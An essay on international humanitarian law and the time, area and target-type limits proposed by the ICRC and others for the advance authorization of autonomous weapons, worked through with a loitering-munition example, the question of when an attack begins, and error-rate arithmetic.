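# Time, area and target limits on the advance authorization of autonomous weapons

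## Advance authorization and the limits proposed for it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Whoever activates it gives an advance authorization, a decision that permits later strikes whose exact target, time and place are still unknown. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that initiated the Geneva Conventions, has urged states since 2015 to agree on international limits for these weapons. The limits it proposed in May 2021 concern what the weapon may strike, where and for how long it may operate, how many strikes it may make, and whether civilians are present. Many states favour similar limits, while others consider national measures sufficient.

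### From activation to strike

The weapon's sensors measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. Software, or a fuse in simple weapons, compares the readings with a target profile, a generalized description of the intended kind of target, such as the outline of a type of military vehicle or its infrared or radar signature. A match triggers the strike. The ICRC's 2025 position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* points out that none of this requires artificial intelligence. A landmine works this way, with a pressure plate as the sensor and a certain weight as the profile, and so do some of the guns that defend warships against missiles.

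The US Department of Defense and the ICRC word this definition differently, but both focus on the selection and engagement of targets without human intervention, as the European Society of International Law's *Filling the Empty Box* notes. In the background paper to its recommendations, the ICRC (2021) classifies a weapon by whether a person chooses the specific target. The category therefore excludes a drone that navigates by itself to a bridge an officer has picked, a missile that locks on to an aircraft the pilot has selected, and software that only advises a human on targets.

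Remote-controlled weapons can easily become autonomous, though. Many can already identify and track targets on their own, and a software upgrade or a change of doctrine would be enough to let them fire on their own too. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) describe how a weapon can become autonomous in effect without any change in technology, if a human mechanically approves every strike the machine proposes.

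For example, a commander who expects enemy armour to move through an area might launch several loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead and circle while searching for a target. The munitions are set to find and strike armoured vehicles inside a 10 km by 10 km box for two hours. The commander knows the target profile, the boundaries of the box, the time limit, the number of munitions in the air and the effect of each warhead. But the commander doesn't know which vehicle will trigger a strike, or when and where the strike will happen, and so can't know who will be near the vehicle. According to the ICRC, forces already use loitering weapons with autonomous modes against radars and possibly against vehicles.

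Every weapon involves some uncertainty. A gunner who shells a crossroads may be wrong about what is there, but the gunner has chosen the place and the moment. Boulanin and colleagues regard autonomous weapons as different in kind. These weapons put distance in time, space and understanding between the decision to use force and its consequences. The consequences generally become harder to predict as the time and the area grow, but how much harder depends on the weapon and the surroundings, so authorizing two hours over a suburb is different from authorizing two hours over open sea.

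Militaries have reasons to accept this uncertainty. Proponents of autonomous weapons expect them to speed up targeting, let each operator control more weapons, and close off an area without soldiers stationed in it. They also expect the weapons to continue an attack when the enemy jams communications. This advantage bears most directly on advance authorization, because a commander who cannot count on a radio link after launch has to include every restraint in the authorization.

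### The law that the authorization has to satisfy

The main rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It had 175 parties as of June 2025, according to the encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Israel and India did not sign. The ICRC also lists the rules below as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty.

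Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against the military side. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralization offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank normally qualifies by its nature, but a civilian truck qualifies only while it is, for instance, carrying soldiers to the front, and it regains its protection when that use ends. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, the attacker must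 presume that it is not.

Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. It also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that the user cannot direct at one or whose effects the user cannot limit as the law requires. If the munitions in the box would dive on any large warm vehicle, and buses also use the road, launching them would be indiscriminate even if the first thing they hit was a tank.

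Proportionality, in the same article, concerns harm to civilians who are not the target. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule contains no ratio, and Boulanin and colleagues stress that the two quantities are unlike each other and that neither is easy to measure, so someone has to weigh them in a particular situation. Destroying a tank may be proportionate in a field but not outside a clinic, and the commander of the loitering munitions does not know the particular situation in advance.

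Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take further precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, and refrain from an attack they expect to be disproportionate. If they learn, even after launch, that the target is a civilian object or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations.

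These duties fall on people, not on the munitions. The difficulty is that the duties depend on facts that can change between launch and strike. The ICRC holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when the weapon is activated, but others dispute this reading.

### The controls of 2020 and the recommendations of 2021

The report by Boulanin and colleagues, a joint project of the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), set out the three types of control on which the later recommendations are based. The first covers the weapon's parameters of use: the type of target, the duration and area of operation, the effects of the warhead, and mechanisms that shut the weapon down. The second covers the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out with barriers, warnings and exclusion zones. The third is human–machine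 interaction, in which a person supervises the weapon and can intervene.

The project drew on a workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts disagreed about why such controls are necessary. Some thought the controls compensate for immature technology, so a more sophisticated weapon would need less control. Others held that the law requires human judgment regardless of what the machine can do. Yet Boulanin and colleagues report that both camps would expect users to exercise all three kinds of control as a minimum. One can therefore support limits without predicting how sensors and software will develop. Support for permanent treaty limits may still depend on such predictions, since the first camp would presumably want limits to loosen as weapons improve.

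The workshop also worked through fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, and found that no single combination of controls is likely to suit every situation. Where one control is weak, the others must compensate. If the enemy can jam the link to the loitering munitions, for example, supervision may fail when the commander most needs it, so the choice of target type and the automatic shutdown become more important. On this view, human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control during a specific attack, a point that Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, makes in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*. An engineer can write an excellent profile of a tank without knowing anything about the box on the day of the launch.

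Until 2021 the ICRC left open whether limits should be set by law, policy standards or shared practice. On 12 May 2021 it recommended new legally binding rules, consisting of two prohibitions and a set of restrictions on all other autonomous weapons.

The first prohibition covers unpredictable systems, meaning those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC reasons that users who cannot anticipate what will trigger a strike cannot limit the weapon's effects or explain afterwards why it hit a particular person or object. Its main concern is machine learning, especially where the targeting parameters change during use. It considers some of these weapons unlawful already, so this prohibition would partly clarify existing law.

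The second prohibition covers systems that target people, and the arguments for it are ethical and legal. The ethical argument is that a sensor match should not determine who dies, because this removes human agency, moral responsibility and respect for the dignity of the person killed. Relying on a sensor match also removes the chance that a soldier will decide not to shoot even when shooting would be lawful. The legal argument is that a person's status depends on conduct and intent, which a standard profile cannot capture, and that this status can change before the weapon strikes. For example, a fighter who is surrendering, or too badly wounded to fight, is protected from attack.

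For everything else the ICRC recommended a combination of restrictions:

- limits on the type of target, such as allowing only military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves;
- limits on duration, geographical scope and scale of use, where scale includes the number of strikes;
- limits on the situation of use, such as allowing only situations where civilians and civilian objects are not present;
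- requirements for effective human supervision, with timely intervention and deactivation.

The background paper bases these restrictions on the risk that a change of circumstances will invalidate what the user determined at launch. The risk rises when the target's legal status can change quickly, when the attack lasts longer, when the area is larger, when the weapon can make more strikes, and when the surroundings are busier. The restrictions correspond closely to these factors. Military objectives by nature have a relatively stable legal status, whereas two identical trucks in the same area may differ in status, and the status of either may change during a two-hour attack. Limits on time, space and number help the user to foresee the effects and supervise the operation, and they leave less opportunity for the facts to change. If no civilians are present, a civilian vehicle cannot trigger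 a strike, and civilians cannot be killed near a genuine target. Supervision is meant to deal with changes that nobody foresaw.

The ICRC also argued from existing practice. Most autonomous weapons in use in 2021 operated in autonomous mode only for short periods, many were fixed in place, and almost all had a human supervisor. A sceptic could reply that armed forces adopted these restraints without a treaty, so none is needed. The ICRC answers that practice is moving towards more mobile weapons, longer operations, more varied targets and use in towns. It also rejects the claim that such weapons will comply with the law better than humans do. It says the proper comparison is between humans who use weapons against targets they have chosen and humans who use weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. This seems to describe a commander's choice correctly, but it does not settle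 which option harms fewer civilians. The background paper supports its answer to that question by reasoning about how the weapons function, not with casualty figures.

None of the recommendations sets a numerical limit, so nobody could tell from them alone whether 100 square kilometres is too large an area, or two hours too long a period, for the commander to authorize. The wording has become stricter since 2021, when the restriction to military objectives by nature and the absence of civilians were only examples, each introduced by "such as". By 2025 the ICRC was asking for both outright, and for a self-destruction or self-neutralization mechanism wherever supervision is not feasible.

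### What makes an authorization valid

A valid authorization can mean a lawful one. Lawfulness depends on the information reasonably available to the commander at the time, not on the outcome alone. An authorization can therefore be lawful even if the weapon kills a civilian whom nobody could have expected in the authorized area, or unlawful even if the weapon happens to destroy only tanks.

Human control can also mean that a person actually exercised judgment. Boulanin and colleagues require users to exercise judgment and intent in the use of force, in addition to having reasonable certainty about the weapon's effects. Article 36 (2016), a British organization that campaigns on weapons, breaks human control into elements that include accurate information on the technology and the context of use, timely human judgment and action, and accountability. An officer who authorizes the munitions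 without looking at the map does not meet this requirement for judgment, even if the area contains no civilians and every strike is lawful. Limits on time and area make it easier for one person to survey what he or she is authorizing, but they cannot make that person do it.

Finally, an authorization may be valid in the sense of being morally adequate, which depends on the ethical theory applied. If results are what matter, the question is whether the munitions put civilians at more or less risk than alternatives such as an artillery barrage on the same ground. Someone concerned with how the decision is made may instead require a human to reason about each use of force. Boulanin and colleagues observe that a strict version of this view would generally rule out autonomous weapons, with a possible exception for uninhabited military targets such as incoming missiles. That exception would not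 cover most armoured vehicles, since they usually have crews. The ICRC's second prohibition would not cover the strikes in the box, because the profile describes a vehicle and not a person, although the ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns extend to any autonomous weapon that endangers people. Reducing the box to one square kilometre and the window to ten minutes would not meet the strict objection, because a sensor match would still determine which crew is killed.

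## What a human must judge at the moment of activation

No rule in force sets a maximum area or duration for an attack with an autonomous weapon. In its October 2025 position paper, the ICRC nevertheless argues that existing law makes such limits necessary, because a commander who launches an attack without them cannot make the legal assessments the law requires. The United States agrees that the law binds people, not machines, but interprets several of the rules differently.

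### The argument for judging in advance

The argument starts from the premise that the duties in Article 57 fall on people. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, such as comparing a heat signature with a profile, but a person still has to determine whether the object is a military objective and whether the machine's process is good enough for this particular attack. States discuss these weapons in a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). A United States paper submitted to that group, *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), also places the duties on combatants and parties to the conflict. According to a summary by the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019), many delegations held that only humans can comply with the law.

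In a 2021 SIPRI report, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac describe states and experts who think the law's main purpose is to prevent unlawful effects, so it matters less who or what does the evaluating. Others take the middle position that people alone are responsible but may rely on machines, and perhaps ought to, where this is likely to reduce unlawful harm. The expert group agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, which leaves open how much of the evaluation they may hand to software.

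The argument's next step is that nobody needs to judge anything after activation. A munition circling over the box matches sensor readings against a profile. It does not assess what destroying a particular tank would contribute to the battle at that moment, or whether that would justify the harm to people nearby. *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Sassòli, 2014) suggested that the system would need constant updates on military advantage to identify military objectives and apply the proportionality rule. But those updates require a working link, and the ICRC would not accept the machine's calculation as a substitute for a human assessment.

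If a person has to judge and no person judges between launch and strike, the judgment must come before launch. The ICRC's statement that the assessments "can only be made before the activation" seems too strong for a supervised weapon, because someone who watches the video feed and can call off a munition can also judge after launch. The ICRC itself asks for this kind of supervision. But when the link fails or strikes come faster than a person can react, nobody can judge between launch and strike. A commander who expects jamming therefore has to plan as if nobody will be able to reassess the strike after launch.

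The commander doesn't know which strike will happen, so he or she must assess every strike that could. The ICRC says users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whoever or whatever triggers them, throughout the area and period of operation. Users must also allow for reasonably foreseeable and relevant changes between activation and strike. The ICRC concludes that they can do this only if strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings limit the number of potential outcomes.

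With the loitering munitions, for example, dividing the 10 km by 10 km box into one-kilometre squares and the two hours into quarter-hours gives 800 combinations of place and time, without counting the different things that might trigger a strike. A commander cannot examine each combination, and so needs a statement that is true of all of them, such as that no civilian vehicle in the box would register on these sensors as an armoured vehicle and that no one lives near the roads. Such statements are easier to make about a small box and a short period, but the variety of possible strikes makes the task harder than their number does. A commander may have to judge more distinct cases for ten minutes at a busy crossroads than for 800 combinations over an empty desert, which may be similar enough to treat as one.

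Software could also narrow the range. Some of the states and experts in the SIPRI report believe that programmers can translate at least part of the legal evaluation into technical indicators, such as conditions under which the weapon must hold its fire. If the munitions held fire whenever they detected people near a vehicle, the commander would only have to judge the strikes that passed this test. Better software might then reduce the need for a smaller box. Opponents reply that military advantage depends on circumstances and has no hard metric, so nobody can program the comparison in advance.

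Even on the more optimistic view, the commander would have to know how well the software works in this terrain and against this enemy. The ICRC also requires an understanding of the sensors, the target profile, the risk of malfunction, and how the system reacts to deception and countermeasures. For example, infrared sensors may perform differently at dusk than at noon, and the enemy may put out decoys. SIPRI finds that both camps expect the user to foresee whether the weapon could have unlawful effects. They disagree about how far technology might one day relax the limits that make that foresight possible.

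### Three answers to when an attack begins

Many of the rules apply to "attacks", so it matters when an attack starts. Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, an attack is any act of violence against the adversary, offensive or defensive. The definition does not cover when an attack begins or ends. This hardly matters for a rifle shot, but a loitering munition may circle for two hours before it explodes.

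The ICRC holds that the weapon carries out a separate attack each time it selects and engages a specific person or object, and that every such attack begins at activation. If five munitions destroy five vehicles at different times, there have been five attacks, all of which began at launch. The ICRC's first reason is that humans must make the assessments and can make them only before activation. Its second is the precedent of the CCW's 1996 amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. Under that protocol, placing a mine indiscriminately is a violation even if no one ever drives over it.

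According to the ICRC, the commander must be satisfied at launch that whatever triggers the strike will be a military objective at the time of the strike. The commander therefore cannot rely only on the facts at launch and must also judge whether they will still hold at impact.

Oddly, this reading means that nobody knows at launch how many attacks have begun. A munition that finds no target and falls harmlessly into a field was never part of an attack, although the commander had to make a full assessment before launching it. One can accept this by saying that the duties apply to possible attacks as well as actual ones. The ICRC acknowledges that views diverge and introduces its own with "it is submitted", the phrase lawyers use for an argument they are asking others to accept.

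On a second reading, the attack begins only when the weapon engages a target. The United States has left room for this reading by pointing out that the rules address attacks, not the firing or activation of weapons as such, and that mere activation might not be an attack. SIPRI discusses a test that could also support it, in which an attack begins once a person or object is in direct danger. But that danger might arise when the weapon selects the object, when it first identifies the object as a potential target, or as early as activation, when everything in the area is exposed to the search, so the test can support the ICRC's answer too.

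Suppose that a munition selects a vehicle ninety minutes after launch and that the attack begins at that point. No human is involved at that moment, so a human must carry out the duties beforehand. The law provides for this, because Article 57 addresses those who plan attacks as well as those who carry them out. The commander must still consider before launch what the munitions may hit and whom they may harm. But until a munition has selected a vehicle, there is no attack to cancel or suspend. A commander who learns during the ninety minutes that refugees have reached the road has only the general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which applies to all military operations.

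The third reading treats the whole operation as one attack. The United States also mentions the possibility that a single firing is only one part of an attack. The commander would then make a single assessment for the two hours, and the attack would end when the munitions were spent, switched off or no longer searching. The duty to cancel or suspend would apply throughout, as it does under the ICRC's reading. But the commander could describe the objective as the armour in the box instead of any particular vehicle, and could weigh the strikes together.

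Additional Protocol I prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separated and distinct military objectives in a town or village as a single objective. SIPRI leaves open whether a weapon may attack several targets in one mission if they all belong to a larger, coherent military objective. It also notes that giving the weapon new instructions mid-mission, such as a different target profile, might begin a new attack. A new attack would presumably require a new assessment, but resuming a suspended attack might not.

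The launch site can also affect what the commander must judge. If the munitions take off 40 km from the box and need no further human action, they are active from take-off under the ICRC's definition, and the commander has to account for what may change during the flight. SIPRI suggests a possible exception for weapons that start searching only when they reach their area of operation, in which case the attack might begin on arrival. That later start would not make the people in the box any safer if the commander last checked the area before take-off.

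### Weighing several strikes together

The result of a proportionality assessment can depend on whether the commander assesses a single strike or a series. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have stressed that the military advantage should be judged for the attack as a whole, not for isolated parts of it. This argument is much older than the debate on autonomous weapons.

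The ICRC accepts, within limits, that a strike's military advantage can depend on the wider attack. In its example, a force sends autonomous loitering weapons against enemy radars as part of a complex air attack on the enemy's air-defence system. Destroying one radar may achieve little if its neighbours cover the gap, but destroying several within the same hour may open a corridor for aircraft, which makes each strike worth more. The commander may take this into account, but the ICRC still assesses the proportionality of each expected strike, using the advantage that strike offers in light of the whole attack. It does not allow the commander to offset a strike that would cause severe civilian harm against several that would cause none.

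A commander can weigh the advantage of several strikes together on two conditions. The strikes must be related, for instance because they are meant to destroy a single composite objective, and the attack as a whole must be a finite event with defined limits. If the armoured vehicles in the authorized area belong to one battalion on its way to a counter-attack, the commander can plausibly relate the strikes to each other. Each strike has to be justified by its own advantage if the munitions are there to hit whatever armour happens to pass. An authorization with no end would seem to fail the second condition, so a time limit helps to define what the commander is weighing.

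Suppose a commander expects five strikes, each destroying one vehicle. Each strike has a one-in-ten chance of happening beside a village clinic, where it would kill about ten civilians. Anywhere else it would kill none. The expected number of civilian deaths is 5 × 0.1 × 10, which is five. A commander who weighs the operation as a whole compares five expected deaths with the destruction of five vehicles and might find this acceptable. A commander who weighs each strike separately has to ask whether killing about ten civilians to destroy one vehicle is excessive. If it is, the authorization must not permit a strike beside the clinic.

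In this case the disagreement may have little practical effect. The commander can redraw the box to leave out the clinic, and both the ICRC and the United States require feasible precautions even where the expected harm is not excessive. But if the ten civilians are on a moving bus that could be anywhere in the box, redrawing it will not exclude them. A strike-by-strike assessment may then rule out the launch, while an assessment of the whole operation may still permit it.

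The United States' *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) comes closer to weighing the operation as a unit. The expected harm depends on how many civilians are in the area while the weapon operates, how well it selects targets, how much its strikes endanger civilians, how many military objectives it may find, and how effective the precautions are. The advantage can include making the friendly force more secure, diverting the enemy's resources and attention, and influencing where enemy forces move. The munitions could provide some of these advantages without hitting anything, since an enemy who knows about them may avoid the road. It is hard to see how the ICRC could credit that advantage to an individual strike unrelated to the others. The definition of the attack therefore affects how much civilian harm a commander may accept.

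### Whether "every possible strike" asks too much

A natural objection is that the law judges commanders on the information they had at the time, not on the outcome alone. The United States takes this view and adds that unintended harm from an accident or malfunction is not in itself a violation. Requiring the commander to ensure that every possible strike will be lawful sounds like demanding a guarantee, which nobody gives for artillery or a missile aimed by hand.

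Read literally, the requirement would rule out almost any launch. Suppose each of six munitions independently has a 2% chance of diving on a civilian vehicle by mistake. The chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%. A strike on an unlawful target is therefore possible, and it would still be possible if the error rate were a hundred times lower.

But the ICRC's wording elsewhere is less strict. It asks commanders to account for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable", and it calls an attack indiscriminate if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. Its proposed prohibition would require that the user be able to understand and predict the weapon's effects well enough to be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. The United States requires the autonomous functions to perform with "sufficient reliability". Both seem to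 apply a standard of reasonableness on this point, and neither says whether 2% would meet it.

The ICRC and the United States differ more clearly over missing information. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack merely to activate the weapon without knowing whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it in the circumstances. The United States emphasizes that information in war may be imperfect or lacking, and that commanders must assess what they have in good faith. Suppose the commander has had no pictures of the northern half of the box since the morning. Under the ICRC's test, the commander should find out what is there or leave that half out. Under the American test, the commander must take feasible precautions but could perhaps launch over the whole box if older reports suggested it was empty.

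The ICRC's requirement is probably best understood as the ordinary standard applied to an unusually large decision. A gunner has to know enough about one crossroads at one moment, while the commander of the munitions has to know enough about every place and every quarter of an hour that the authorization covers. The standard for each strike is no higher, but the commander needs much more information, and the amount grows with the area and period authorized. A commander who finds this excessive can authorize a smaller area or a shorter period.

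Commanders can rely on others for this information. The engineers know the error rate, intelligence officers know the traffic on the road, and a legal adviser knows the rules. The United States stresses that different people in the chain of command have different duties. SIPRI reports that some want a single commander to bear responsibility for the decision to use the weapon, while others think several people can share it. Critics of sharing fear that no one would then be fully responsible. Its defenders answer that many people already take part in military decisions, and that this works if it is clear who decides what. For an advance authorization, someone would at least have to recognize that the error rate from the test range and the traffic on the road must be considered together.

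How much certainty a state wants to demand also depends on what it hopes to gain from the weapons. Schmitt and Thurnher, in *Out of the Loop* (2013), a response to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban, point out that the United States and its allies have an interest in using lethal force with less risk to their own troops. The United States also claims a benefit for civilians. It suggests that a system which targets enemy forces entering an area might be more discriminate than a marked minefield or artillery fire, and that using it could count as an additional precaution. This is a good argument under Article 57, which requires the attacker to choose among feasible means. It doesn't settle whether an attack is proportionate, since a strike can cause less harm than artillery would and still cause too much.

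*Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives states some help in working this out for concrete cases. It asks what a commander needs to know to deploy an autonomous weapon and to use it afterwards, and whether the weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous weapon used for the same effect. The compendium has 43 scenarios, according to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026). Each scenario has variables, such as the reliability of intelligence, the presence of civilians or the state of communications, which come in favourable, adverse and uncertain versions.

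One could treat the box the same way by asking whether the commander would still launch if the last report on the road were six hours old or the radio link were likely to fail. The compendium deliberately gives no legal answers. Persi Paoli and colleagues cite earlier UNIDIR research, which found that many disagreements about autonomous weapons come from long-standing differences in interpretation. That is certainly true of the argument about the attack as a whole. A commander who gets the facts right may therefore receive different legal advice depending on the army.

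### The duty to cancel or suspend

A commander must judge an attack before launch, but Article 57(2)(b) also obliges attackers to cancel or suspend it if it proves unlawful after launch. Even careful advance judgment may therefore never be enough by itself.

Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) concludes that an attacker must be able to assess the expected civilian harm and to suspend or cancel the attack. The ICRC requires information that is up to date at launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. It infers from the continuing duty to cancel or suspend that advance instructions alone are not sufficient precautions. Some states and experts further infer that users must keep the weapon under some form of direct supervision. One view at the expert group's 2019 session was that human judgment must be close in time to the attack to be meaningful.

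Other governments reject the inference. SIPRI reports their objection that a general requirement of supervision could make "fire and forget" missiles unlawful, which armed forces use routinely and cannot recall after launch. They also doubt that a supervisor adds much when fighting happens at machine speed. In air defence, a person may have too little time to understand the situation before the incoming missile arrives, and the machine may be better placed to take the precautions. They think the duty depends on what is feasible in the circumstances.

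The wording partly supports both sides. An attacker has to act when a problem "becomes apparent", which does not obviously require the attacker to keep watching. But the duty would mean little if attackers could escape it by making sure they never learned of any problems. The duty of constant care and the duty to do everything feasible to verify the target both count against such deliberate ignorance. The ICRC's summary of the rule refers to doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack, so the ICRC too accepts that sometimes nobody can.

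The comparison with missiles is weaker for long operations. Someone who fires a missile at a chosen tank has just judged that tank, and the situation has little time to change before impact. The munitions may strike two hours after launch, at a vehicle that nobody has looked at. Anti-vehicle mines are a closer precedent, because they can wait much longer and nobody can stop an individual explosion. The United States cites them to show that a commander can comply with the law without intending to hit a specific tank. They also show that the law can permit a weapon that nobody can call back, though states have added specific rules for mines on monitoring, fencing and how long they may remain active.

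Feasibility also depends on which weapon the commander chose. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse the failure to take a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. Where a remotely piloted drone could do the same job and let an operator abort the strike, the rules may require the drone. If the enemy is jamming all links, the drone will not work, and the alternative may be an artillery barrage that is worse for civilians. The commander could then be justified in launching an autonomous weapon that cannot be recalled, as long as every foreseeable strike was acceptable beforehand.

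The ICRC does not rule out launching weapons that users cannot supervise, since it accepts automatic self-destruction or self-neutralization in such cases. Accepting this is inconsistent with holding that advance judgment can never be sufficient. It is more defensible to hold that advance judgment may be all the law can require when recall is not feasible and no better means is available. The limits on time, area and targets must then be tight enough for that judgment to remain sound until the weapon stops working.

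A commander who can still reach the munitions after launch must keep assessing the attack. Suppose a report arrives after forty minutes that families are leaving a village in the box and driving along the road among the armoured vehicles. If it becomes apparent that the munitions would hit the families' cars, or that striking a tank would kill too many of them, the commander has to call the munitions off, even if the decision to launch was lawful.

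## Limits on the type of target

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to strike only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, because the legal status of these targets will probably not change between the weapon's activation and its strike.

The restriction would largely preserve what armed forces already do. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980 and adopted by more than twenty other states, fires at incoming missiles and aircraft. The law professor Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that most automated weapons have so far had targets of this sort, but he expects machine learning to widen the range of targets. The ICRC wants states to agree on the restriction before that happens. The expert group's drafts contained it in 2025, and the ICRC asks for its return in its *Working Paper Submitted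 to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

### Four routes to becoming a military objective

Under Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the State Department's legal adviser described the same definition as customary law in 2016, according to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, an entry in an online guide to the law of cyber operations.

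A tank contributes to military action by its nature, because it is built for fighting. This is true whether it is parked or driving to the front, so a commander can usually judge its contribution hours ahead.

A civilian truck requisitioned to carry soldiers qualifies as a military objective by its use, but only until the soldiers get out. A hotel that houses troops also qualifies by use. That status may last for weeks but can end the morning the troops leave, and the building will look the same from the air.

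A bridge that enemy forces are about to cross qualifies as a military objective by its purpose, meaning its intended future use, and perhaps also by its location. Because this status depends on the enemy forces' plans, they can end it by choosing another route.

A target profile can describe a truck, a hotel or a bridge, but not the facts that make it a lawful target. The ICRC considers purpose especially unsuitable for a profile, because the user has to infer how the enemy intends to use an object from clues that differ from case to case. It concludes that nobody may classify whole groups of objects as military objectives in advance, except to some extent those that are military objectives by nature.

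The restriction hardly limits a commander who wants to attack the hotel or the bridge. They do not move, so someone can pick the building or the span and fire an ordinary guided missile at it, which is not an autonomous attack. The restriction matters much more for trucks, cars and boats, which a commander may want to attack without knowing where they are.

A hill can be a military objective because of its location, and armies sometimes fire at ground to deny it to the enemy. The ICRC's commentary on the protocol limits objectives of this kind to the combat area. *Military Objectives by Location*, a post on the military law blog Articles of War, sees little reason for this limit when the other three routes have none. But even if a commander may attack the hill, that alone does not permit the munitions to attack every vehicle on it. Sari cites the Dragomir Milošević case, in which the appeals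 chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal refused to accept the character of a zone as proof that attacks inside it were lawful, and insisted on examining who and what the attackers had targeted in each incident.

### Recognition errors and changes of status

An order to strike only tanks is only as effective as the target profile the munitions use. The commander thinks in terms of a legal class, "enemy tanks", while the software compares measurements such as outline, heat and speed. The attack can therefore go wrong if the profile matches something outside the class, such as a bus or a tractor, or if it matches a tank that is no longer a lawful target.

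Better sensors reduce recognition errors but may not prevent errors caused by a change in a target's status. Suppose intelligence officers identify 20 trucks that are carrying soldiers, and the munitions can recognize those exact trucks without error. If five have returned to civilian use before the munitions find them, a quarter of the strikes will hit civilian objects.

The ICRC expects its restriction to reduce both problems, because military objectives by nature have a more stable status and usually look and sound different from civilian objects. A merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon that searches for the sonar signature, shape and direction of travel of a type of enemy submarine. But a weapon that searches for utility trucks used by soldiers could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

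People have the least stable status of any target, which is one reason the ICRC would exclude them. Surrender or a serious wound can change a soldier's status within seconds, and there is no agreed way to surrender. The United States and Canada, among others, take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle may look much like one about to shoot, and a wounded soldier may lie still, gesture incoherently or crawl towards the enemy for help. A swarm of weapons that could not recognize such people might leave no survivors, and using it could violate the ban on denying quarter. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposes to ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, as well as those whose target profile otherwise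 represents a person.

The target profiles of weapons aimed at objects differ in how closely they match the legal class. The Harpy, one of two Israeli weapons that Sari compares, is a loitering munition made by Israel Aerospace Industries. It flies to a set area, listens for radar emissions, compares each one with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. The emission is what puts the object in the legal class, so the profile and the class can differ little. According to the manufacturer, the Harpy also aborts its attack if the radar stops emitting. This gives some protection if the target's status changes, since the weapon will not strike a radar that its crew has switched off or abandoned.

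Rafael's SPICE-250 guided bomb uses machine learning to recognize types of target in camera images. An operator normally assigns each bomb a particular target, but Sari considers a similar weapon that searches an area on its own for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. It would identify them by learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones. Its reliability would depend on how well those features distinguish a self-propelled gun from, say, a large excavator with its arm extended.

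Sari concludes from this that an autonomous weapon must carry out part of the verification of its target, a conclusion the ICRC would not accept. The duty to verify applies to the particular object that the weapon is about to strike. A commander can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. At launch there is no particular object yet, so the commander cannot finish verifying it. Sari argues that anyone who reserves all legal assessment for humans must either hold that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not, or accept that the machine does part of the verification.

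This seems a fair criticism of the ICRC's views on delegation, but it does not weaken the case for limiting target types. If the machine's match completes the verification, the quality of the match matters even more. A commander has better reason to rely on that match when the weapon is searching for an active air-defence radar than when it is searching for a truck.

### What a 1% error rate means on a busy road

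A low error rate can be misleading when civilian objects greatly outnumber targets. Suppose the area the munitions search contains 10 enemy armoured vehicles and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The software examines each vehicle once, recognizes 95% of the armoured vehicles, and misidentifies 1% of the civilian vehicles as armoured.

On average, the munitions will then correctly match 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 armoured vehicles and wrongly match 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 civilian vehicles, so about 49% of the matches will be correct. If six munitions strike the first matches they find, in random order, about three of them will hit civilian vehicles. Recognising every armoured vehicle would raise the share of correct matches only to 50%, because there would still be 10 false matches alongside the 10 correct ones.

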